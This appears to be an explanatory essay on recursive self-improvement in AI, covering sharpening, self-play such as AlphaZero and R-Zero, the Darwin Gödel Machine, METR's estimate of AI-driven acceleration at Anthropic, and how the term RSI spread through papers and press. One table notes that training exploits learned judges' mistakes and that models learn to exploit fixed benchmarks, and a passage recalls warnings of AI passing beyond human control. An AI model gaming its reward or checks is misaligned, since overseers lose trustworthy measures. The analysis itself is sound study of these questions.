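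A language model gives a probability to every possible answer, but it writes one word at a time. Although the probability of a finished answer is easy to calculate, finding the most probable answer can require a search too long to carry out. A model may therefore give a good answer a higher probability than any other and still rarely write it.

Sharpening is training that shifts a model towards the answers it rates most highly. The simplest version scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, the same kind of reward as in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. The researchers sample 50 answers to each question, keep the most probable one and fine-tune the model on it. Afterwards, the model can often give on its first attempt an answer that it previously found only by sampling many.

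The method depends on what Huang and colleagues call coverage. Let y* be the most probable answer to a question. The cost of sharpening grows roughly in proportion to

C = E[1 / π(y*|x)]

where π(y*|x) is the probability that the original model gives to that answer and E is the average over questions. If the model writes the best answer one time in 20, C is 20. If it writes that answer one time in a million, C is a million. Sharpening can therefore make an occasional success reliable, but it is hopeless for an answer the model almost never writes. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this cost, though only under further assumptions about the structure of the model.

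Any reward of this kind works only if the model's most likely answers tend to be right. In the tests, correct answers did tend to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones.

Huang and colleagues trained models in four combinations of model and task, and accuracy rose in all four by 2% to 19% relative to the original model's most predictable answer. They had chosen combinations that already looked promising and reported the best version saved during training, so the results show that sharpening can work but not how often it does.

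In a related test, most of the models produced at least one correct answer to nearly every question when given 50 attempts at each. Some of that is luck, because 50 guesses at a true-or-false question will almost always include the right one. But the result also suggests that a better way of choosing among the attempts could have brought further gains without any new knowledge in the model.

### The solver–verifier model

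Song and Huang explain where the gains come from. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict how they unfold. They compare the model as a solver, which writes a single answer, with the same model as a verifier, which chooses the best of 16. If S is the solver's ability and V the verifier's, their equations amount to

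dS/dt = αE and dV/dt = βE

t is training time, and E is a driving force that grows with the gap V − S. α and β set how fast the solver and the verifier improve, respectively. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up. If E is linear in the gap, both abilities approach their limits exponentially, with most of the improvement at the start.

They tested this on four small models over ten rounds of training. The accuracy of Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, rose from 30.3% to 45.1% on competition mathematics and from 73.4% to 88.5% on grade-school problems. Both gains are on the questions the model practised on, though it never received the answers. The exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the models' measured progress.

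That close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because many formulas produce a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. Sun and colleagues also fitted the curves to the models' uncertainty about their answers, and lower uncertainty does not always mean higher accuracy. On competition mathematics, two of the models eventually became less accurate as they became more certain, which would be an improvement according to the equations.

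The researchers also replaced some of the self-chosen answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. On competition math, where DeepSeek-V3 was far ahead, this added 1.2 points for one model and 3.4 for the other. On grade-school problems, self-training alone had brought both models close to DeepSeek-V3's accuracy, and adding DeepSeek-V3's answers made almost no difference to one model and slightly hurt the other. Using the outside answers early or late in training made little difference.

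### A worked model of levelling off

For the gains to continue, the judge would have to become able to recognise better work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's ability is 50, the best its judge can recognise is 70, and each round of training closes half the gap. Ability rises to 60, then 65, then 67.5, and never passes 70.

Now suppose the judge improves too, and its ceiling rises by *b* points for every point of ability the model gains. The table shows the model's ability after each round.

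| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Round 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Round 2 | 65 | 67.5 | 70 | 71 |
| Round 3 | 67.5 | 73.1 | 80 | 83.1 |
| Round 4 | 68.8 | 77.3 | 90 | 96.4 |
| Limit | 70 | 90 | None | None |

With a gap of G, a round raises ability by G/2 and the ceiling by bG/2, so the next gap is G × (1 − (1 − b)/2). For *b* below 1, the gap keeps shrinking and the gains add up to

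total gain = 20 / (1 − b)

At *b* = 0.5, the total gain is 40, so ability ends at 90. At *b* = 1, the ceiling rises as fast as the model's ability, so every round adds 10. When *b* is above 1, each round adds more than the last. The share of the gap that a round closes affects how quickly ability approaches the limit but not where the limit is. The solver–verifier equations give the same total gain if no gap remains at the end, with *b* equal to β/α.

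Any value of *b* above zero counts as recursive self-improvement (RSI) under the loosest definitions, because improvement then helps to produce more improvement. An intelligence explosion requires *b* to stay above 1 for many rounds. Even then, a constant *b* gives exponential growth per round, and faster growth would require *b* to keep rising or the rounds to get shorter.

Early results can't easily distinguish these cases. After three rounds, a loop with b = 0.9 has gained 28.5 points and one with b = 1.1 has gained 31.5, a difference that could disappear in the noise of a test. But the first will stop after a total gain of 200 points, while the second will not stop as long as *b* holds. (Ability here is not a percentage score on a test.)

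### What experiments suggest about *b*

The gap mostly narrowed in the experiments by Song and Sun, which implies that *b* was below 1. Sun and colleagues assumed this in their equations, but the narrowing supports it for the models they tested. In self-rewarding training, the model's judging improved slightly as its answers did, so *b* was probably above zero.

Some evidence comes from agents that rewrite their own code. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* ("How does AI 'teach itself'?"), by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), describes a comparison from the Darwin Gödel Machine project. The agent's score on a programming test rose from 20% to 50%, a gain of 30 points, when the part that proposed changes could improve too. With that part fixed, the score reached only 39%, a gain of 19 points. If both runs had levelled off, the formula would put *b* at about 0.37. This is only a rough illustration,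 because the runs may not have reached their limits and the worked model was not designed for this kind of loop.

In a test by the start-up Weco, also described by 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, an improved agent took over the job of improving the next version. It made progress faster but reached no higher final score. In the worked model, this corresponds to closing more of the gap each round while the ceiling stays the same.

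Developers can also try to raise the judge's ceiling by training the judge. Chen and colleagues discuss a 2026 method in which a model trains its own verifier, and they consider it an open question whether this removes the circularity or just moves it elsewhere. They also describe a company's training process that repeatedly improved a model's behaviour without producing any knowledge of how to run the next round better. In that case, *b* would be close to zero for the process as a whole.

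These findings concern particular tests and loops. The value of *b* for AI development as a whole also depends on computing power, experiments and the returns to research effort.

### Which signals can support a loop

In their July 2026 survey, Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can tell a loop whether it has improved.

| Signal, strongest first | What it offers | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
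| Proof checkers and similar formal tools | They accept only what follows from fixed rules | They cover few tasks |
| Software tests, compilers and benchmarks | They show what happens when the program runs | A wrong program can pass, and models eventually learn to exploit a fixed benchmark |
| Reward models and other learned judges | They can score almost any kind of answer | They are limited by their own competence, and training exploits their mistakes |
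| The model's own confidence or consistency | It is cheap and always available | It is the easiest signal to exploit |

The survey finds that self-improvement has gone furthest where the signals are strongest, but calls this a qualitative pattern, "not a measured law". It also cites methods that improved performance in mathematics or programming with no outside check. Sharpening can explain those gains, since a model's own confidence is useful wherever its more confident answers are more likely to be correct.

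The Mirror Loop experiment tested the lowest-ranked case, in which models get no outside feedback. Models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded their earlier text. When they were given a single outside check in the third round, they began adding new content again. The experiment tested revision rather than training, and new content isn't necessarily better, but the result fits the view that a loop needs some outside information.

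The judge in the worked model had a ceiling because it sometimes mistook bad answers for good ones. A sound proof checker removes that source of error because it never accepts an invalid proof, however capable the model becomes. The loop can still stall if the model never finds correct answers to the remaining problems, which is the coverage limit again, or if it runs out of problems worth practising on.

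### Training on checkable mathematics and code

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same kinds of automatic check as STaR and ReST-EM. Those methods discarded answers that failed the check, but reinforcement learning can use them to make similar answers less likely. The approach became prominent with reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025.

In a common version, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and a program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average from each score. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts receive +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

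If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every adjusted reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, because it gets the easy ones right on every attempt and may never solve the hardest ones. New problems of suitable difficulty can extend the gains, as long as a person or an automated system can mark the answers.

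A correct reward does not guarantee stable progress. Chen and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Lin in which a model trained on programming tasks with a reliable pass-or-fail reward. The share of tasks it solved on its first attempt rose and then collapsed during the same run, sometimes almost to zero. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier versions did not prevent the collapse. Since the reward was correct throughout, the problem was in how the training process used it.

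This finding counts against the simple account of levelling off, in which a loop with a good judge approaches a limit and stays there. Real training can overshoot and lose what it gained. The finding also counts against the assumption that an open-ended loop needs only a strong verifier.

Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that models can carry out some checkable search procedures but fail to internalize them when trained on written examples, even though a perfect checker supplies correct ones.

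### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, is the best historical evidence that self-training doesn't always stall early. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves and given only the rules, with no human games to learn from. Within hours it had overtaken Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs.

Before each move, AlphaZero searched through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. The search usually found a better move than the network would have picked alone. DeepMind trained the network to predict the move the search would choose and who would win. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from.

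In the worked model, the search is the judge, and its ceiling rises as the network improves. AlphaZero also never ran out of suitable problems, because its opponent was always about as good as it was. Applying the rules gave the correct result for every finished game and took almost no effort.

AlphaZero's gains from self-training slowed as training went on, but they lasted long enough to take it far beyond human play. It improved only at board games. Getting stronger at chess didn't make it better at designing learning methods, so it never improved the training process that DeepMind's researchers had built. AlphaZero shows that self-training can take a program beyond human ability, but it isn't an example of AI designing better AI.

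### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Two projects from 2025 tried to give language models something like AlphaZero's endless supply of opponents. In Absolute Zero, one model invents problems and solves them, without using any outside set of problems. For example, it might write a short program and then work out what the program will output. A separate tool runs the code to check that the problem is valid and the answer is right.

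R-Zero takes turns training two copies of a model, a challenger that writes problems and a solver that attempts them. The challenger earns the highest reward when the solver succeeds about half the time. If the solver's chance of success is *p*, the variance of its rewards is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.09 at 10% or 90%. Problems of medium difficulty therefore give the solver the most varied results to learn from.

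卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that R-Zero raised the average scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 points in general reasoning. After several rounds, the labels R-Zero used as correct answers became less reliable, and the model's performance fell.

R-Zero's labeling method may explain the decline. It has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. This is a form of consistency, the weakest signal in Chen and colleagues' ranking. These labels are least trustworthy when the solver's attempts disagree, and the challenger is rewarded for writing problems that make them disagree. AlphaZero could seek out difficult positions without this problem because the rules of chess are just as reliable in those positions.

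Absolute Zero's tool avoids this weakness, but self-play can still fail if the problems become repetitive. Chen and colleagues describe challengers that settle on a narrow range of rewarded problems, leaving the solver little new to learn. They also cite a 2026 study that found two conditions for stable self-play: control over what enters the training data, and a reward tied to something real. When either condition failed, self-play usually collapsed.

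There is also a theoretical reason to expect more from such loops. In a position paper that the survey cites, Tom Schaul argues that an agent in a closed system could master any ability if its feedback is informative and matches the goal, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity. This argument doesn't imply that gains must stop after three rounds. But the first two conditions are hard to maintain as the agent improves. R-Zero's labels are an example of the first failing, and the repetitive challengers are an example of the second.

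### What machine-checked proofs show

Formal mathematics meets the condition on feedback better than almost any other subject. In 2026, AI systems produced new proofs that computers could check line by line. Chen and colleagues describe systems that repair a proof over many rounds with "essentially no risk" of accepting a false improvement. They also describe self-play, in which one part of a system proposes theorems and another tries to prove them.

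These proofs show that a strong verifier can support a very long search. A system can make thousands of failed attempts without any of them passing as a success, and people can trust the result without trusting the model that found it. The proofs are also evidence against the claim that AI systems can only repeat what people have already written down.

We can learn much less from them about self-training. A system can find a proof by making many attempts with its weights fixed, but this doesn't make the model better at the next problem unless developers train it on what it found. Even then, the success may be due more to pretraining, computing power, or the people who chose the problem and stated it precisely. The checker examines only the finished proof, so it can't show which of these caused the success.

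Researchers could measure how much of the gain comes from self-training by comparing a model before and after it, using the same problems and computing budget. A third version, trained on proofs from other sources, would show whether it matters that the model wrote its own. Chen and colleagues cite experiments of this kind on code repair, which separate the value of feedback from the value of trying again, but they give no such breakdown for theorem proving.

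### The five questions

| Question | AlphaZero | R-Zero | Verifiable rewards on a fixed set of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | The network's weights | The weights of the challenger and the solver, and the problems they use | The model's weights |
| Who or what decides that the result is better? | The rules of the game | The solver's most common answer in training, standard tests afterwards | Answer keys and software tests |
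| Does the improved system carry out the next round? | Yes, it plays the next games | Yes, it writes and solves the next problems | Yes, it makes the next attempts |
| Do the gains shrink? | Yes, but only far above human level | They reverse after several rounds | They tend to as useful problems run out, and they can reverse |
| Which choices do people still make? | The games, the search and the learning method | The starting model, the rewards and the learning method | The problems, the checks and the learning method |

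In all three cases, people supplied the learning method, and it stayed the same throughout. As 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 puts it, a model that writes its own problems changes what it learns but not how it learns. To change how it learns, an AI system would have to work on the learning method itself.

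## AI systems doing AI research

The leading AI companies now use AI systems to work on learning methods and to do much of the other work of building a model. In 2026, they usually mean this loop when they talk about recursive self-improvement (RSI). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes it using six phases of AI research listed by the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

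Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if training skipped the problems it always gets right. The researcher asks an agent to test the idea. The agent edits the training program, trains a few small models with and without the change, fixes a crash and reports which models did better. The researcher decides whether to believe the result and whether to use the change in the next large training run. If the resulting model is better at programming, agents that run on it can do the next similar job with less help.

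In AI-feedback training, an AI scores, compares or rewrites answers to requests, and the results change how one model behaves. AI research uses a question, code and computing time to produce a method that can improve every later model. Anthropic calls some of these methods compute multipliers. In a video for investors, transcribed by Willison (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown explains that with a 4x multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of computing power needs only 25. A second, independent 4x multiplier would reduce that to about six.

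A feedback method can be one component of this loop. An AI judge scores answers during a training run but doesn't change the training method. An agent doing research might change the method by rewriting the judge's instructions, or test whether a different judge produces better models. AI systems can also do research that involves no AI feedback. For example, Brown says that Anthropic's Mythos model got Claude running on a new make of chip in three days, a job that once took dozens of engineers months.

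### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a small example of an AI system doing AI research. It consists of a language model and a program that gives the model its instructions and tools. The system proposes changes to that program, including the part that proposes changes, and a programming test shows whether each new version does better. The model's weights stay fixed. Scores rose less when the part that proposes changes could not improve, so some of the gain seems to have come from the system getting better at changing its own program.

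Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, sort kinds of self-improvement by what the system can change. In RLAIF and Constitutional AI, it can change the weights, the training data and the objective, but not the model's architecture or the code around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the code around the model but not the weights. It is more recursive than most AI-feedback training, because the improved agent carries out the next round. But it improves a program that uses an existing model, and that model still limits what the program can achieve.

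### What Anthropic reported in June

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code rather than their value.

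Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent AI evaluation group METR, tried to estimate how writing eight times as much code affects research output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

The steps that AI doesn't speed up limit the total gain, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

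1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the whole job goes 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, the job would go only five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Staff estimates are weaker evidence. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

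Anthropic also gives every new model the same test, which is to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train real models 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, and it shows great progress on a task where people set the goal and software checks the result.

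The weak-supervision project gave agents more freedom. The question was how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one, so here a feedback method was itself the subject of AI research. The measure was

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the weak model's own performance and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. With an invented floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a result of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%. Two researchers recovered about 23% in a week. Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared findings with one another, recovered 97%.

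The agents spent a total of 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing on the problem, perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people. Their method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result is still striking because people had been expected to keep designing experiments for longer than they kept coding.

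### Can Claude choose what to do next?

Anthropic tested a small part of the research judgment that people still supply. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then had Claude models read each session up to that point and propose a next step. Another Claude, which could read how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred the best model's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

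These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person's next move had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test shows that newer models are getting better at avoiding some human mistakes, not that they are overtaking human judgment. It also relies on a Claude judge, as does Anthropic's finding that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May. If AI judges favor answers like their own, that bias could also affect evidence about automated research.

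In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development as of August, up from zero in February. ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that the company counts Claude as leading when it can complete most of a task "end-to-end from a high-level prompt", still under human supervision. About 90% of the work was done in "collaboration", meaning Claude does large chunks under close human direction. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap.

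This measures who does the work, but not how much faster the work goes. A quarter of the tasks could account for much more or much less than a quarter of the difficulty.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

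By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. This figure measures running time, and one person can run several agents at once, so it doesn't mean that agents did three times as much useful work. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a good deal.

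Two of OpenAI's other measurements show how much depends on people. Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did more of every kind of research work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of what they wrote.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure output, meaning how fast the models themselves were improving, rather than inputs such as lines of code and hours of agent time. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

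The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower because the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

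METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the rate without AI would have been about 1.2.

The 80% figure is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio adds that most of the tests have answers a program can check, and recent training methods are designed to improve performance on such tasks, so the models may not have advanced as fast in the other skills that research requires.

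A new training method can also speed up AI progress without AI systems helping with the research. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, when developers began to use more reinforcement learning and let models compute for longer before answering. One of its four measures, from a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. That measure may have missed the gains because recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits.

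The public record may make progress look slower than it is. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the public models could be seen as making one jump with Mythos and otherwise improving at their old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models fit that reading less well, and recent additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### How much faster researchers must be working

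If METR is right, AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.)

Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods, and AI has mainly sped up the methods. If better methods used to provide a share *s* of all progress and the growth of computing power hasn't changed, doubling the total requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

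(1 + s) / s

This is 3 if methods provided half of past progress and 2.5 if they provided two-thirds, which matches Cotra's range. Cotra then uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so making discoveries 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten.

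That number depends heavily on the square root, which is an assumption. Even so, a large gain in research labour can produce a much smaller gain in progress, and this applies to any claim of RSI. A company could automate most of its researchers' work and still not set off an intelligence explosion.

### A test that agents failed

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do research without human direction. They gave agents two research questions from papers that people had written but not yet published, without giving them access to the papers. The human researchers then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. According to Salvaggio, the agents kept pursuing approaches that had obviously failed. They could raise a score by trial and error, but they couldn't work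 out what evidence would settle the question or recognise when to start again.

The agents in the weak-supervision project did much better, possibly because they had a score to raise.

Kirgis and colleagues' result is compatible with METR's estimate. Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental, with developers scaling something up, finding out what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If so, agents that can't settle an open research question on their own could still double the pace of a company where people choose the questions and judge the evidence. Kirgis and colleagues' result counts against the claim that this loop could already run without those people.

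### The five questions

| Question | AI-feedback training | The Darwin Gödel Machine | AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes? | A model's weights, or a judge's | The program around a fixed model | Code, training methods and, through them, the next model |
| Who or what decides that the result is better? | An AI judge or an answer key, then people's tests | A programming test | Tests and AI reviewers for many steps, people for the important ones |
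| Does the improved system carry out the next round? | Sometimes, by writing or scoring answers | Yes | In part, and its share is growing |
| Do the gains shrink? | Usually within a few rounds | Unclear | By METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic has sped up |
| Which choices do people still make? | The method, the requests and the tests | The model, the test and the goal | Priorities, which results to trust and what to release |

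### Is it an error to call AI feedback RSI?

Some researchers would dispute that AI-feedback training is being misread as recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the Associated Press article *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), John Thickstun counts the code that models have written for their successors as a kind of RSI. If improvement is gradual, there is no obvious point at which to start calling it RSI.

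Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, make the most developed case for this view in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They write that weak, non-autonomous loops are "arguably already at play" and describe three routes. AI can write better code and designs for AI systems. It can produce data, such as proofs, software or reasoning, that later models learn from. And groups of agents can specialise, then use the resources they save to specialise further.

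The second route includes much of AI-feedback training. One model writes solutions, a filter keeps the good ones, and the next model trains on them, so the first model's work saves effort for the next. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which has made people far more capable in recent history, with genetic change contributing little. On this view, it would be odd to count only code rewriting as recursive self-improvement.

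But they define RSI more narrowly, as AI helping with AI research, which leads to better AI systems that can help with research even more. AlphaZero, one of their examples of the data route, got better only at games, and nobody showed that the harmless assistant of 2022 had become better at AI research. Both training processes are loops that improve something, but the improvement doesn't feed into the part of the process that would produce larger improvements later.

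Weston and Foerster agree that self-improvement takes many forms, and Weston co-wrote the papers on self-rewarding models and self-taught evaluators. But they classify RLAIF and Constitutional AI as self-evaluation, separate from RSI, which they describe as a "currently theoretical vision". Another category covers loose, metaphorical uses of "self-improvement" in the media and industry. They recommend that people and AI do research together, which they call co-improvement and expect to be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. Most of what Anthropic measured in September, with Claude working under close human direction, fits co-improvement better than autonomous RSI.

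People who want a threshold for RSI set it at different levels. A low threshold requires the improved system to be better at producing the next improvement. A higher one requires this effect to be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham examine whether it would be in a July note for METR (2026). In the worked model of levelling off, these thresholds correspond to *b* above 0 and *b* above 1. Anthropic's definition of RSI also requires full autonomy.

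A threshold can also be a point on a continuum. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatic" acceleration, which Cotra summarises as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Cotra believes the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July. Neither judgment requires an AI that works alone, and METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

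The definitions lead to quite different expectations.

| What counts as RSI | What a reader can expect if the claim is true | What would test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI feedback in training | The new model may pick up the judge's strengths and mistakes; nothing follows about the pace of progress | A description of the training method |
| AI does some share of the research | People spend less time on each result, and progress speeds up if the other steps keep pace | Shares of work and rates of progress, tracked over several generations |
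| Each gain makes the system better at producing the next | With the same budget, the new system produces a better successor than the old one would have | A comparison between the two, with everything else held fixed |
| The acceleration sustains itself | Progress keeps accelerating even if staff and computing power grow no faster than before | Years of data, or a reliable estimate of the returns to research |
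| AI builds its successor with no human help | Computing power sets the pace, and people are no longer a bottleneck | A successor that no person helped to design |

Using the loosest definition is therefore an error only when it leads readers to expect what a definition further down the table describes. "RSI has begun" is true of Constitutional AI in the first sense. A reader who then expects each Claude to arrive sooner than the last is using a different sense, and the 2022 experiment offers no evidence for RSI in that sense.

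The term "recursive self-improvement" fits the research loop better than it fits AI-feedback training. Anthropic's speed-up test gives successive models the same research task, and the newer ones do far better. This is a small version of the comparison in the third row, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the earlier models' work, and the task is only one step in building a model. Genewein and colleagues want researchers to find scaling laws for recursive improvement, so that early measurements could predict when a loop will level off. They also warn that a loop could stall if methods for evaluating results don't improve as fast as the systems that produce them.

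## How descriptions changed between papers, practitioners and the press

In December 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that they had trained a harmless assistant "through self-improvement". Ten months later, a public list of AI research included AI feedback as an example of "recursive self-improvement". The 2022 experiment did not test whether the assistant became better at improving AI. The wording changed gradually, and several of the people who changed it were quite careful.

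### Practitioners' lists

In late December 2022, the AI safety researcher Thomas Woodside posted *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress*, a list of eleven projects from that year. One was the Constitutional AI paper, in which Anthropic "used language models, rather than humans, for feedback". In others, Nvidia used AI to design nearly 13,000 circuits for its newest chips, DeepMind found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and a code-completion tool made Google's engineers more productive.

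The title claims only that AI was speeding up AI progress, and Woodside hedged even that, writing that some of Google's engineers "are presumably working in AI". The entry on Anthropic is slightly too strong, because people had still judged helpfulness. Woodside did not mention recursive self-improvement (RSI), but by 30 December a commenter had linked to the list under a post called "Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML".

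"Supervising AIs Improving AIs", a 2023 research agenda by Quintin Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler, divided improvements into better training algorithms and better training data, and classed Constitutional AI as a data improvement. They wrote that models could already do many simple data tasks as well as people but were "quite far from human-level at AI research". This contrast is close to the distinction between AI-feedback training and automated AI research.

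Their picture of the future blurred the distinction again. They imagined AIs that "self-augment" by running experiments to gather new data and training themselves or a successor on it. They cited existing work on model-written data as a sign that AIs were starting to take over such improvements. They also pointed out that GPT-4 had probably learned from GPT-3's text, in which case one model influenced the next without anybody planning it.

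The term "recursive self-improvement" appears in Woodside's *Examples of AI Improving AI*, a list from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that had 39 entries by October 2023. The introduction mentions AI feedback that replaces human feedback and AI systems that design chip circuits, then reports a warning that "this 'recursive self-improvement,' if scaled up", could take AI beyond human control. Woodside attributes the warning to others, puts the term in quotation marks and includes the condition "if scaled up". Still, "this" refers to both examples, and the first work cited is Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so a reader could fairly conclude that AI feedback is a small-scale version of what Bostrom feared.

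In one entry, a language model gives itself feedback on its own answers, which improves the answers but doesn't change the model. In others, GPT-4 searches for new neural network designs, or language models help automate machine learning experiments. That work could, at least in principle, improve later models.

Not every practitioner used stronger words as time went on. In the newsletter Import AI, Clark told readers "Don't get too excited" about ReST-EM and repeated the researchers' caveats about the human work it needed. But Clark also described it in more memorable terms than those caveats, as a sign of life for "AI bootstrapping".

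By 2026, some research papers were describing older methods as recursive self-improvement (RSI). *CARE* (2026), which presents "grounded recursive self-improvement" for customer-service agents, starts its history of RSI with the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. The history continues with STaR, self-rewarding models and SPIN. Zelikman and colleagues had written only that STaR lets a model "improve itself", and SPIN depends on human demonstrations, which it compares with the model's responses. *CARE* does explain the difference between bounded and open-ended improvement two paragraphs later.

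Wen (2026), in a survey also called *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, uses the term more strictly. Wen reserves it for turning gains into "a stronger capacity to produce subsequent gains", and adds that repeated optimisation is not enough. By that standard, calling STaR recursive self-improvement would require evidence that its second model was better than its first at producing a third.

### The Atlantic in February 2024

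The best-known articles on the subject often contain both the misreading and its correction. In *Things Get Strange When AI Starts Training Itself*, Wong (2024) reported for The Atlantic that AI companies were "using machines to train machines". The article links to the papers on ReST-EM and self-rewarding models, among others.

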